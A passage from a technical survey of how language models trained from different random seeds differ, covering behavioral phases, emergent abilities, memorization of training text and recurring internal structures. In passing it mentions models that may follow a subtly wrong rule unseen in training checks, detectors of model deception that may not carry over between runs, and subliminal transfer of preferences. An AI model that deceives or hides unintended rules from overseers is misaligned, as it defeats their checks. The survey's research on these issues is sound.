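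The KL results come from a small sample of English text. The five seeds include seed 3, an outlier at 410M, which may make the 410M runs look less alike than they normally would be.

### The same phases in different architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines how much of this depends on how a model is built and trained. It compares 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each run separately, from Pythia and PolyPythias (14M to 12B parameters), Stanford's GPT-2 runs and 18 small models trained for the study. The 18 new models include six seeds for each of three architectures: the transformer, which is the standard design for language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. For any one seed, all three were trained on the same text in the same order. The 73 checkpoints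 from each of these new runs are public, though training lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

The researchers took tens of thousands of words in natural sentences and recorded the probability each model gave them. They tried to predict these probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a training corpus, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. At the best-fitting point in training, the three together explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. After the first training steps, they always explained at least half.

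Every model went through the same three phases. It first came to rely on word frequency, then shifted toward longer word sequences, and then changed more slowly. Among the 18 new models, predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 on, across architectures as well as seeds. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later than the smaller.

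A correlation of 0.93 is compatible with a κ of 0.5 because the two measure different things. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that predict words only from their frequencies would correlate almost perfectly even if one were much more confident than the other. A correlation over many thousands of words mostly reflects the gap between common and rare ones, while performance on a benchmark question depends on small differences between a few plausible answers. So the similarity that Michaelov and colleagues found is real but coarse, and it is little help in predicting whether two runs will share a specific skill.

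Comparing seeds also exposed a misleading result. The 345M GPT-2 runs seemed to diverge near the end of training, but the cause was one odd checkpoint, at step 256,000 of a single run. If that had been the only run, researchers could have mistaken the checkpoint for a late change in behavior.

### Abilities that some runs never acquire

As models get larger, some benchmark scores stay near zero and then jump. Some researchers think that larger models cross a threshold and gain a new, "emergent" ability. Others attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which can make gradual progress look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) proposes that a jump can come from chance differences between seeds. On some tasks, runs of the same recipe split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, with few in between (a bimodal distribution). Larger models are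 more likely to succeed, and this probability may rise smoothly with size, but someone who trains only one model per size sees a sudden jump.

No released suite has enough seeds to test this properly, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own models. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. The clusters remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone does not explain the clusters.

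For a more realistic case, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. In 80 runs with different seeds, they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and continued training. When multiple-choice questions made up one tenth of the new training data, one group of runs scored near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. The 1.5B version had no failing group with the same data. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because guessing gives 25 percent and the split was mostly between models that had relearned to answer in the right format and models that had not. Randomizing two layers is also a much smaller change than a new pretraining run.

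Their grammar experiment is closer to a safety problem. They trained 80 copies of a small model to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two different rules, only one of which is correct English. They then tested each copy on new sentences to see which rule it had learned. With six layers and mostly helpful training data, most copies used the correct rule every time, but some never did. Results on the question-formation examples did not distinguish the two kinds of model. A model trained to behave well could differ from copies trained with other seeds in the same way, by following a rule that matches the intended one only on the training examples.

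Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in the released Pythia and PolyPythias checkpoints. They tested all ten runs at each of the five sizes on a few simple tasks, such as continuing a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. They counted a run as having an ability if its top prediction was correct at the end of training, then searched its checkpoints to find when it began to get the answer right.

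On the repetition task, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, and the rest succeeded at widely different steps. At 160M and 410M, all ten runs succeeded, on average earlier than the smaller models. These results overstate how uniform the runs are, because the main test used one prompt per task. When the researchers tried several versions of the repetition task at 410M, only seven of the ten runs solved every version. The step at which the ability appeared also varied between versions within a run.

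The timing of some transitions varies much less across seeds. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), all five seeds of a small model went from fragments to whole words at around steps 230 to 250. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), induction heads, a well-studied kind of attention head, also emerged at similar times across three seeds. Changes that help with nearly every sentence seem to come at similar times across seeds, while narrower skills can come late or not at all.

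The order in which models learn skills may vary less than the timing. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested public models from 410M to 13B parameters on 91 simple tasks, using about 20 checkpoints per model. They ranked the tasks by when each model first reached 80 percent accuracy. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between rankings averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Models generally learned copying early and multistep arithmetic late.

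When Liu and colleagues instead used a definition based on when a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They used one run per model, so they did not measure seed variance directly. But models from different families also have different initializations and data orders, so a strong effect of the seed on the overall order would have lowered the correlations. Two skills of similar difficulty could still easily switch order between seeds.

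### Predicting an unwanted behavior from one run

A developer who can predict when a harmful tendency will appear can test more heavily around that point or change the data beforehand. One earlier run of the same recipe may be enough to predict this if the tendency follows from broad statistics of the text. In PolyPythias, models learned grammatical gender between steps 100 and 1,000, and at the same time shifted abruptly toward words for men. The timing was similar across seeds. A benchmark of more varied stereotypes gave noisier results, which van der Wal and colleagues attributed to the benchmark rather than to real differences between runs.

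If a behavior has irregular timing, one run is weak evidence of when it will appear in the next. Suppose every run eventually develops the behavior, at a step that varies by chance. After one run, there is a 50 percent chance that the next one develops it earlier. After n runs, the chance that the next one develops it earlier than all of them is 1/(n + 1), which is still about 9 percent after ten runs. If some runs never develop the behavior, its absence from the first run is even weaker evidence about the second.

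A developer can test its own checkpoints during training, so it may not need a forecast from another run. Liu and colleagues suggest using simple tasks to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. This is probably better than relying on another run when a behavior has a reliable test that takes few resources. But a score can rise or fall between checkpoints without any lasting change. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found frequent swings of this kind, both in total scores and on individual questions, and larger models were not reliably steadier. Averaging the weights of neighboring checkpoints reduced the swings. Forecasts remain useful for behaviors that take many resources to test or that appear only after post-training.

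An unwanted behavior may depend on abilities that emerge at different points in training. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a preference from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop separately. Some checkpoints passed on preferences well but picked them up poorly, and others did the reverse. Researchers who tested only one of these abilities would misjudge when the risk begins.

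None of these studies tracked deception or resistance to correction across pretraining seeds. They measured basic abilities, and applying their results to those behaviors is guesswork.

### What checkpoints can't show about causes

Saved checkpoints show when something changed, but several things often change together. Around steps 1,000 to 2,000 in the Pythia models, the learning-rate warmup ends, benchmark answers first become non-random, the slow reconvergence starts, and the models get better at using earlier text. Any of these changes might cause another, or the warmup might cause several of them.

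More seeds do not help much here, because every run in the suite has the same learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues note that early changes may happen at such consistent times across seeds that comparing runs can't show which changes are connected, and that researchers may have to intervene in training to find out. The outlier runs are hard to interpret for a different reason: there are only two, and they differ from the other runs in both initialization and data order.

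Researchers who work only with saved weights tend to be careful about claiming causes. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) studied how Pythia's weights change between checkpoints. When a change coincided with an event that others had reported, they noted it but made no claim about the mechanism. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) used Ai2's checkpoints from an unstable 7B run to identify two possible causes of the instability: shrinking values in the early layers, and a few values that grew unusually large. Both were present in the same run, so the checkpoints could not show which one mattered, and Merrill proposed changing the training method to prevent them.

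Some experiments use saved checkpoints to test what causes a new ability. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before a model could do a task and the first checkpoint at which it could. They ran the earlier model with the later model's attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on the others) in up to 16 attention heads. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the new attention patterns produce the new ability. The experiment does not explain why those patterns appeared tens of thousands of steps earlier in one run than in another.

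Answering that requires changing the training and checking whether the timing changes. In a small experiment of this kind, the same team trained 160M-parameter models from four seeds, with and without a short first stage on artificial data. The extra stage made one ability appear earlier but had no consistent effect on another. The researchers warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions when the timing varies this much.

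## Memorization: what checkpoints and known data order make measurable

It is often hard to tell from saved checkpoints what caused a change in a model, because so much changes at once. Memorization is easier to study because the suspected cause is a particular passage of training text. If the data order is public, a researcher can look up the step at which a run trained on that passage and compare the checkpoints from before and after it. Developers care about memorization mainly because models can reproduce private or copyrighted text.

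### Two definitions

A passage is extractable if a model continues it word for word from its opening. To test this in Pythia, Biderman and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, gave the model the first 32, and had it generate the next 32 by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. They counted a passage as memorized only if all 32 generated tokens matched the original.

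This test needs only one model, and it measures a leak that could happen in ordinary use. But a model can pass the test on text it never trained on, because some text is easy to predict. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers filtered a set of memorized passages out of the pretraining data and trained new models, which could still complete some of the passages.

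The all-or-nothing rule is also sensitive to small changes in output. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of a sample of passages that earlier work had listed as memorized by Pythia. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences in hardware and software. Few individual tokens changed, but one wrong token out of 32 is enough for a passage to fail.

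Counterfactual memorization is the improvement in a model's performance on a passage that comes from having the passage in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a passage x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′]

S and S′ are random subsets of the data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is the model's performance on x, measured here as the share of tokens it predicts correctly. E is an average over possible subsets and the randomness in training, so estimating it requires many training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112M parameters on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. They estimated mem(x) by subtracting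 the average accuracy on x of the models that had not trained on it from that of the models that had.

A document can score low on counterfactual memorization and still be extractable. In a dataset of news articles, one report written in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the models that hadn't trained on it had trained on nearly identical notices. A model might still reproduce that notice word for word. Counterfactual memorization is more useful for deciding whether removing a document would help, and extractability is more useful for checking what training text a released model could reveal.

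Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that averaging over runs measures memorization for a recipe, while someone checking a released model wants to know what that model memorized. For a single model, let Y_c(x; g) be its performance on x at checkpoint c if it trained on x at step g, and Y_c(x; ∞) its performance if it had never trained on x. Memorization is then

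Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

Researchers can observe only the first term and have to estimate the second. Using the extractability test amounts to assuming that the second term is zero, which is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a predictable one.

### What a public data order adds

Suppose a passage is in batch 50,500 of a Pythia run and nowhere else in the data. The checkpoints at steps 50,000 and 51,000 then show the model before and after it trained on the passage. If the model gets much better at predicting this passage between the two checkpoints, and no better at similar text, training on the passage is the likely cause. Without the data order, a researcher couldn't tell whether the improvement came from training on the passage or from the model getting better at English in general.

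Eichin and colleagues followed passages that Pythia 1B had memorized by the end of training, including some that appear at most five times in the data. By step 1,000, the model's loss was already lower on even these rarer passages than on comparison passages. Eichin and colleagues take this and similar results as evidence that much memorization happens very early.

But by step 1,000 a run has gone through only 0.7 percent of its training text. A passage with five copies at random positions has about a 3 percent chance of having appeared by then, so memorization of those copies can't explain most of the early gap for the rarer passages. Those passages were probably easier to predict from the start, or the corpus contained near-copies that the count missed. Eichin and colleagues simulated training on each passage at each checkpoint instead of looking up when the run reached it, so their analysis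 does not separate these explanations. Someone could separate them using the public data order.

### Forecasting which passages a model will memorize

A developer might want to know before a large run finishes whether the model will memorize certain sensitive passages. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast this for Pythia 12B. They predicted that the finished model would memorize the same passages as either a smaller Pythia model or an early checkpoint of the 12B run itself.

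Precision is the share of passages forecast to be memorized that the finished model did memorize. Recall is the share of the model's memorized passages that the forecast predicted. Recall matters more here because a developer who wants to keep medical records out of a model's answers needs to know about every record the model will memorize.

| Forecast from | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
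|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 410M model | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B after 105 million sequences | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The compute shares are estimates based on model size and number of training tokens. If a small model memorizes a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but the large model also memorizes passages that the small one does not. Even the 6.9B model, at more than half the compute, missed a fifth of what the 12B model memorized. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the partly trained checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

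With one run per size, it is unclear how accurate a forecast could be. Some of the misses come from the difference in size, but a second 12B run might also have memorized a somewhat different set of passages. In the experiment that filtered out memorized passages, the retrained models could still complete a fairly stable number of them across repeated pretraining runs, but the sets of passages did not overlap very much. Those passages may be borderline cases, and runs probably agree more on text with hundreds of copies. PolyPythias would allow a direct test of this agreement in models up to 410M.

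Eichin and colleagues got better forecasts by using more than the model's loss on a passage. They break down the effect of a weight update on that loss as follows:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce this loss fastest. Memorized passages had high alignment with updates from their own text. For passages with more than five copies, updates from the rest of the data tended to raise their loss again, which may be why memorizing them takes repeated copies.

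At step 10,000 of Pythia 1B, 7 percent of the way through training, a simple classifier using the loss alone was right for 84.4 percent of passages. Adding these measures raised its accuracy to 90.6 percent. For the 6.9B model, they raised accuracy from 77.3 to 88.3 percent. However, the test used only 128 passages, half of them memorized. If a model memorized one passage in a hundred, a classifier that was right for 90 percent of both memorized and unmemorized passages would raise about eleven false alarms for every memorized passage it correctly identified. Computing the measures for a whole training corpus is also infeasible. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) still lists forecasting which specific passages a model will memorize as an open problem.

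### Whether timing matters

The original Pythia paper tested whether a model is more likely to memorize text it sees late in training. If timing made no difference, memorized passages would be spread evenly over the run, and the number per batch would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events at a constant rate. The counts for the 12B model fit this distribution very well, and Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order had little effect on memorization.

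Lesci and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using the same suite. They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

estimate = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

Ȳ is the average log-probability that a checkpoint assigns to a group of passages. The first bracket is the increase in Ȳ, since just before step g, on the passages the model trained on at that step. The second is the increase over the same period on held-out passages. If Ȳ rose by 12 on the trained passages and by 9 on the held-out passages, the estimate would be 3.

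The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, and that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. An earlier copy of the passage would violate the second assumption, so Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text. They sampled 100 passages from every thousand steps, plus 2,000 held-out passages. Because the checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, they treated all passages between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at once.

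The immediate effect of training on a passage was largest early in the run and roughly followed the learning rate. Much of this effect then faded, and by the end of the first pass through the data it was statistically undetectable for many of the earlier passages. Memorization was strongest for the last passages. Larger models memorized more and for longer, while the method detected no lasting memorization in the 70M model. The overall pattern at 410M predicted the pattern at 12B well, which is encouraging for research on small models, though this result concerns averages and not specific passages.

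Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the Pythia paper to different measures and statistics. One plausible reason is that most extractable passages have many copies in the training data, so the position of any single copy hardly matters. Average log-probability can detect much weaker memorization.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, which studies how a developer could prove that someone else's product uses its model. They ranked training passages by the probability the suspect model assigned them and correlated this ranking with the passages' place in the developer's data order. Because the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no correlation. Pythia 6.9B trained on deduplicated text showed a clear correlation with its own data order, while the other Pythia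 6.9B model, which trained in a different order, showed almost no correlation with that order. The test also worked on fine-tuned models. It was run on more than 40 of them, based on Pythia and OLMo models from 1B to 12B parameters, and all but six had a p-value of at most about one in a hundred million.

### Hubble: inserting text at random

One drawback of natural training text is that the number of times a passage appears is related to the kind of passage it is. A software license, for example, appears thousands of times and is also formulaic. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this by choosing the number of copies at random. They removed matching documents from a web corpus, then inserted book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. For smaller sets of text, they used only some of these levels.

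The core release has eight models, one for each combination of size (1B or 8B parameters), training length (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and whether the training data included the inserted text. The insertions make up only 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and did not hurt general performance. The checkpoints and training data are also public. Passages were randomly assigned a number of copies, so if passages with 16 copies have a lower loss than passages with none in the same model, the copies caused the difference, apart from sampling error.

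Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from the same number of copies than models trained on 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus. The 8B models memorized text from fewer copies than the 1B models did. When an 8B model was trained on 100 billion tokens that included just 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the biography could pick out the missing detail almost every time.

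Six further 1B models each received the inserted text in only one half or quarter of training. The model that received it in the first quarter showed no memorization of it in the team's tests at the end of training. The model that received it in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received the same text spread over the whole run. This agrees with Lesci and colleagues and supports putting sensitive text early in training if a developer has to include it. But the tests give only a lower bound on memorization, and a better attack might still recover some of the early text.

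The choice of measure affected the results here too. For Wikipedia passages in one 8B model, memorization showed up in the loss at 4 copies but in exact recitation only at 16. Membership inference, which predicts whether a passage was in the training data, was barely better than chance for passages with one copy and nearly perfect for those with 64.

### How many runs this research used

Most of these studies used one pretraining run for each size or condition.

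| Study | Pretraining runs | What more runs would add |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 400 per dataset | Already needed many, some without each document |
| Biderman and colleagues, forecasting | One per size | Separating the effect of size from chance |
| Lesci and colleagues | One per size | Estimates for a recipe and for single passages |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | One under test, with an unrelated run as a control | Little, since the claim is about one model |
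| Wei and colleagues | One per condition | Error bars on differences between conditions |
| Eichin and colleagues | One per size | A check that the same signs predict memorization in other runs |
| *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* | Several | Already needed several to measure overlap |

One run was often enough because the researchers compared many passages within it, as Hubble did for copy counts. Hubble's results on dilution and timing compare different models, so variation between runs could contribute to them. The dilution effect is probably real, since it appeared on nearly all tasks. Three additional 1B models, each with only one category of inserted text, also closely matched the model that had every category. But these models shared nearly all their training text, so they are at best a partial substitute for repeat seeds.

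*Beyond Frequency* (2025), another memorization study of Pythia, used one pretraining run per model size. It says that greedy decoding eliminates the need for multiple runs with different random seeds, which is true of the seeds used to sample a model's answers but not of the pretraining seed.

### What extra seeds can identify

Halfway through training, runs with different data orders have trained on different halves of the corpus. Because the order is random, a random subset of about five of the ten PolyPythias runs of one size will have trained on any given passage that has no copies. The difference in average performance on the passage between those runs and the rest estimates counterfactual memorization at that point in training. This is much like the experiment with 400 models, but it requires no new training.

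Ten runs give a rough estimate for any one passage. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the score on that passage, the standard error with five runs in each group is

σ√(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63σ

With groups of 100 and 300 models, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12σ. Researchers would have to average over roughly 30 similar passages to get the same precision from PolyPythias, assuming the chance differences on those passages are independent. They could also sort the runs by how long ago each trained on the passage to see how fast the effect fades.

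The same checkpoints could help with membership inference. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) explains that the strongest attacks need several "reference" models for comparison, which are often too expensive for researchers to pretrain. Halfway checkpoints from nine sibling runs would provide a few without further training.

Each PolyPythias seed packs the documents differently, so researchers have to match passages between runs by their text. A passage may also follow a different document in each run or be split across two sequences. A test that uses only the first 64 tokens of each sequence would cover different passages for each seed.

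Few studies have compared runs in this way. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used three PolyPythias runs at 160M and three at 410M to see which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage. The patterns were broadly similar across seeds, except in the 410M outlier run with seed 3. The study also suggests that data order adds somewhat more variation than initialization, but this comparison is unreliable because the initialization-only runs had reverted to the original run's weights.

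If every run trains on the whole corpus, comparing final checkpoints across seeds cannot measure the effect of including a given passage, because no model was trained without it. The comparison can measure the effect of timing, since the passage appears at a different step in each run, but this effect is confounded with the learning rate, which follows the same schedule in every run.

PolyPythias may be a partial exception. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens and a Pythia run uses 300 billion, so each run leaves out about a tenth. If every seed shuffled the full corpus, each would leave out a different tenth, and about two thirds of documents would be missing from at least one of the ten runs. Researchers should be able to check this with the released data files. But for most documents, only one or two runs that had never trained on them would be available for comparison.

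Paired corpora like Hubble's are a much better way to measure the effect of including a passage in the training data. Repeating a Hubble pair with several seeds, and randomly choosing a new number of copies of each passage every time, would also help distinguish passages that are easy to memorize in any run from those that one model happened to memorize.

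## Interpretability: which internal structures recur

Interpretability researchers look for the parts of a model that produce its behavior, and they usually study one model at a time. If they find the attention heads that one model uses to copy a repeated name, another run of the same recipe might have similar heads in the same place, similar heads somewhere else, or a different mechanism. This matters for safety because some proposed safeguards depend on a model's internals. For example, a detector that checks a model's internal state for signs of deception takes work to build, and a new pretraining run might make it useless.

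In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues discussed the "universality hypothesis", which says that networks trained on similar data develop similar parts. If it held strictly, researchers could catalogue the parts once and look them up in every later model, but if it mostly failed, they would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Early results for single neurons were discouraging. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same text across models, though those few were often easy to interpret.

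### What counts as the same mechanism

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If someone swapped two heads in a layer along with all their weights, the model would behave exactly as before. So a finding about "head 2 in layer 3" can't carry over to another run as it stands. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence" on which parts of two models can match:

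| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the part does | Both models have heads that look at the previous word |
| Developmental | When the part forms | These heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Which layer it is in, or how far up the network | These heads are about halfway up |
| Relational | How it interacts with other parts | These heads are one layer below the heads that use their output |
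| Configurational | Where it lies in the space of weights or activations | These heads' weights fall in the same region |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, while the other four help measure how close a match is. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, match well across models on four of the five axes. They perform the same function in models of many sizes, form at similar times, work together with heads that attend to the previous token, and tend to be at similar relative depths.

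A functional match can be hard to establish even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits, sets of connected parts that together produce a behavior, on different variants of the same task. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit for one variant explained the model's behavior on the other, but not the reverse. Researchers who find different circuits in two seeds should therefore check how much the circuit changes within one seed when the prompts change slightly, because they could otherwise mistake an effect of the prompts for a difference between seeds.

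### Attention heads across seeds

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on a simple kind of head, one that looks at the token just before the current one. The score for head h on a sentence of n tokens is

R_h = [1/(n − 1)] Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token j when processing token i. Trott computed this for every head in nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), using ten English stories and 16 checkpoints per run, and then followed the highest score in each run.

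In all four sizes, the score rose sharply around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs, with only the training step as input, explained 95 percent of the variance. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Curves that start low and rise once will correlate highly anyway, so the shared onset is better evidence than the correlations. The onset is known only approximately, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

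Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. Part of the difference in peaks may reflect the number of heads, since the best of the 410M model's 384 heads is likely to score higher than the best of the 14M model's 24.

The position of the heads varied more. At 14M, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and the layers matched even less well between model sizes. Someone who had studied only one 14M run could have wrongly concluded that the training recipe always puts the strongest heads in the same layer.

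Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for a more specific ability. They looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In all nine 14M seeds, attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning grew fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the most of this attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

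This may be largely the same finding as Trott's. In the test sentences, the disambiguating word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so any head that attends to the previous token will score well. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the original 14M run by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads still attended to "friendly", but the other switched to the inserted words. They also disabled both heads by zeroing the matrices that control their attention, which hurt the model's performance more than disabling two other heads in the layer. But they ran these two checks only on the original 14M and 410M runs, so the comparison across seeds shows where heads attend and when they start, but not whether they have the same function in each run.

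*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines function more directly by studying a stage in training when models do worse than chance on prompts with a repeated name. The dip appeared in all nine 160M runs tested, and accuracy averaged 27.7 percent at the lowest point. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name shifted every run toward the right answer, though the size of the shift varied more than twofold. So the repetition contributes to the error in every run, whichever heads are responsible. However, the nine runs are not fully independent, because they include the three initialization runs whose weights had reverted to those of the original.

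*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares whole models rather than single heads, using four seeds of a 3M-parameter model with two layers of eight attention heads each. The researchers randomly perturbed the weights of one head at a time and measured how the loss on each token changed relative to the overall loss. This gave 16 numbers per token, one for each head. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar numbers close together.

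The four maps looked much alike, with the same kinds of token (word endings, digits, repeated phrases) in the same regions. But the runs used different heads, and different numbers of heads, for the same jobs:

| Seed | Previous-token heads (layer 0) | Current-token head (layer 0) | Induction heads (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |

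The induction heads are in the second layer in every seed, but they had to be, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer and this model has only two layers. The maps could also match across seeds more easily than it appears, since a single dimension accounts for 95 percent of the variation between tokens in seed 1, the run that Wang and colleagues studied most closely. The seeds did differ in a finer detail. A group of tokens for blank space separated from the rest partway through training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4, and Wang and colleagues don't know why.

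These studies mostly date a mechanism by what the heads do rather than by the model's answers, which can lag behind the mechanism. *Learning to Read Out* gives an example from Pythia 1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are", but passing the same internal state through the finished model's last layer made "are" more likely. The internal state already encoded that the subject was plural, and the last layer at step 1,000 did not yet use that information. If all seeds begin to answer correctly at the same step, that step may mark when the last layer changed rather than when the mechanism under study formed.

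### Feature dictionaries and the rotation between runs

Many ideas in a model don't correspond to a single head or neuron. For each token, a model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, called its activation, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such directions. It first computes a strength for each of its features and then rebuilds the activation x from them:

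fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The vector eᵢ determines which activations switch feature i on, and dᵢ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The constants bᵢ and c are also learned. Training makes x̂ close to x while penalizing large strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time. Ideally, each feature then has a recognizable meaning, such as "this text is French", and together the features form a dictionary of what the model represents.

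McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a dictionary for each of nine Pythia 70M seeds. A common way to compare two dictionaries is to match each feature's direction in one with the direction in the other that has the highest cosine similarity. At intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. By this measure, the seeds had learned nearly the same features.

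McCann then applied the dictionary from one seed to the activations of another and measured the explained variance:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always giving the average activation x̄. From layer 2 onward the scores were negative, as low as −2.11, so the dictionary reconstructed the other model's activations less accurately than the average activation would have.

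A rotation repaired most of this. The procedure, called orthogonal Procrustes, works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer. Subtract the averages and stack the activations in two matrices, A for the model with the dictionary and B for the other, with one row per token.
2. Find the rotation R (reflections are allowed) that minimizes ‖BR − A‖, the total distance between corresponding rows. There is an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.
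3. Multiply the second model's activations by R and give the result to the first model's dictionary.

After this step, explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the layer.

It makes sense that runs would differ by a rotation, because the starting weights are random and nothing ties a meaning to a particular direction. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every layer's weights to match would leave a model's predictions almost unchanged. As this account predicts, McCann's rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Earlier work on image networks also supports the account. A rotation aligned the later layers of networks from different initializations as accurately as a more flexible linear map did (described in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026).

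But the 99 percent match is hard to reconcile with random rotations. A dictionary has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so if those activations are rotated, the directions dᵢ should be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 4,096 others has a cosine of only about 0.16. The paper does not report how McCann initialized the dictionaries. If they all started with the same random weights, many directions may have stayed close to where they started, especially since the activations came from only about 65,000 tokens. The dictionaries would then match regardless of what the models had learned.

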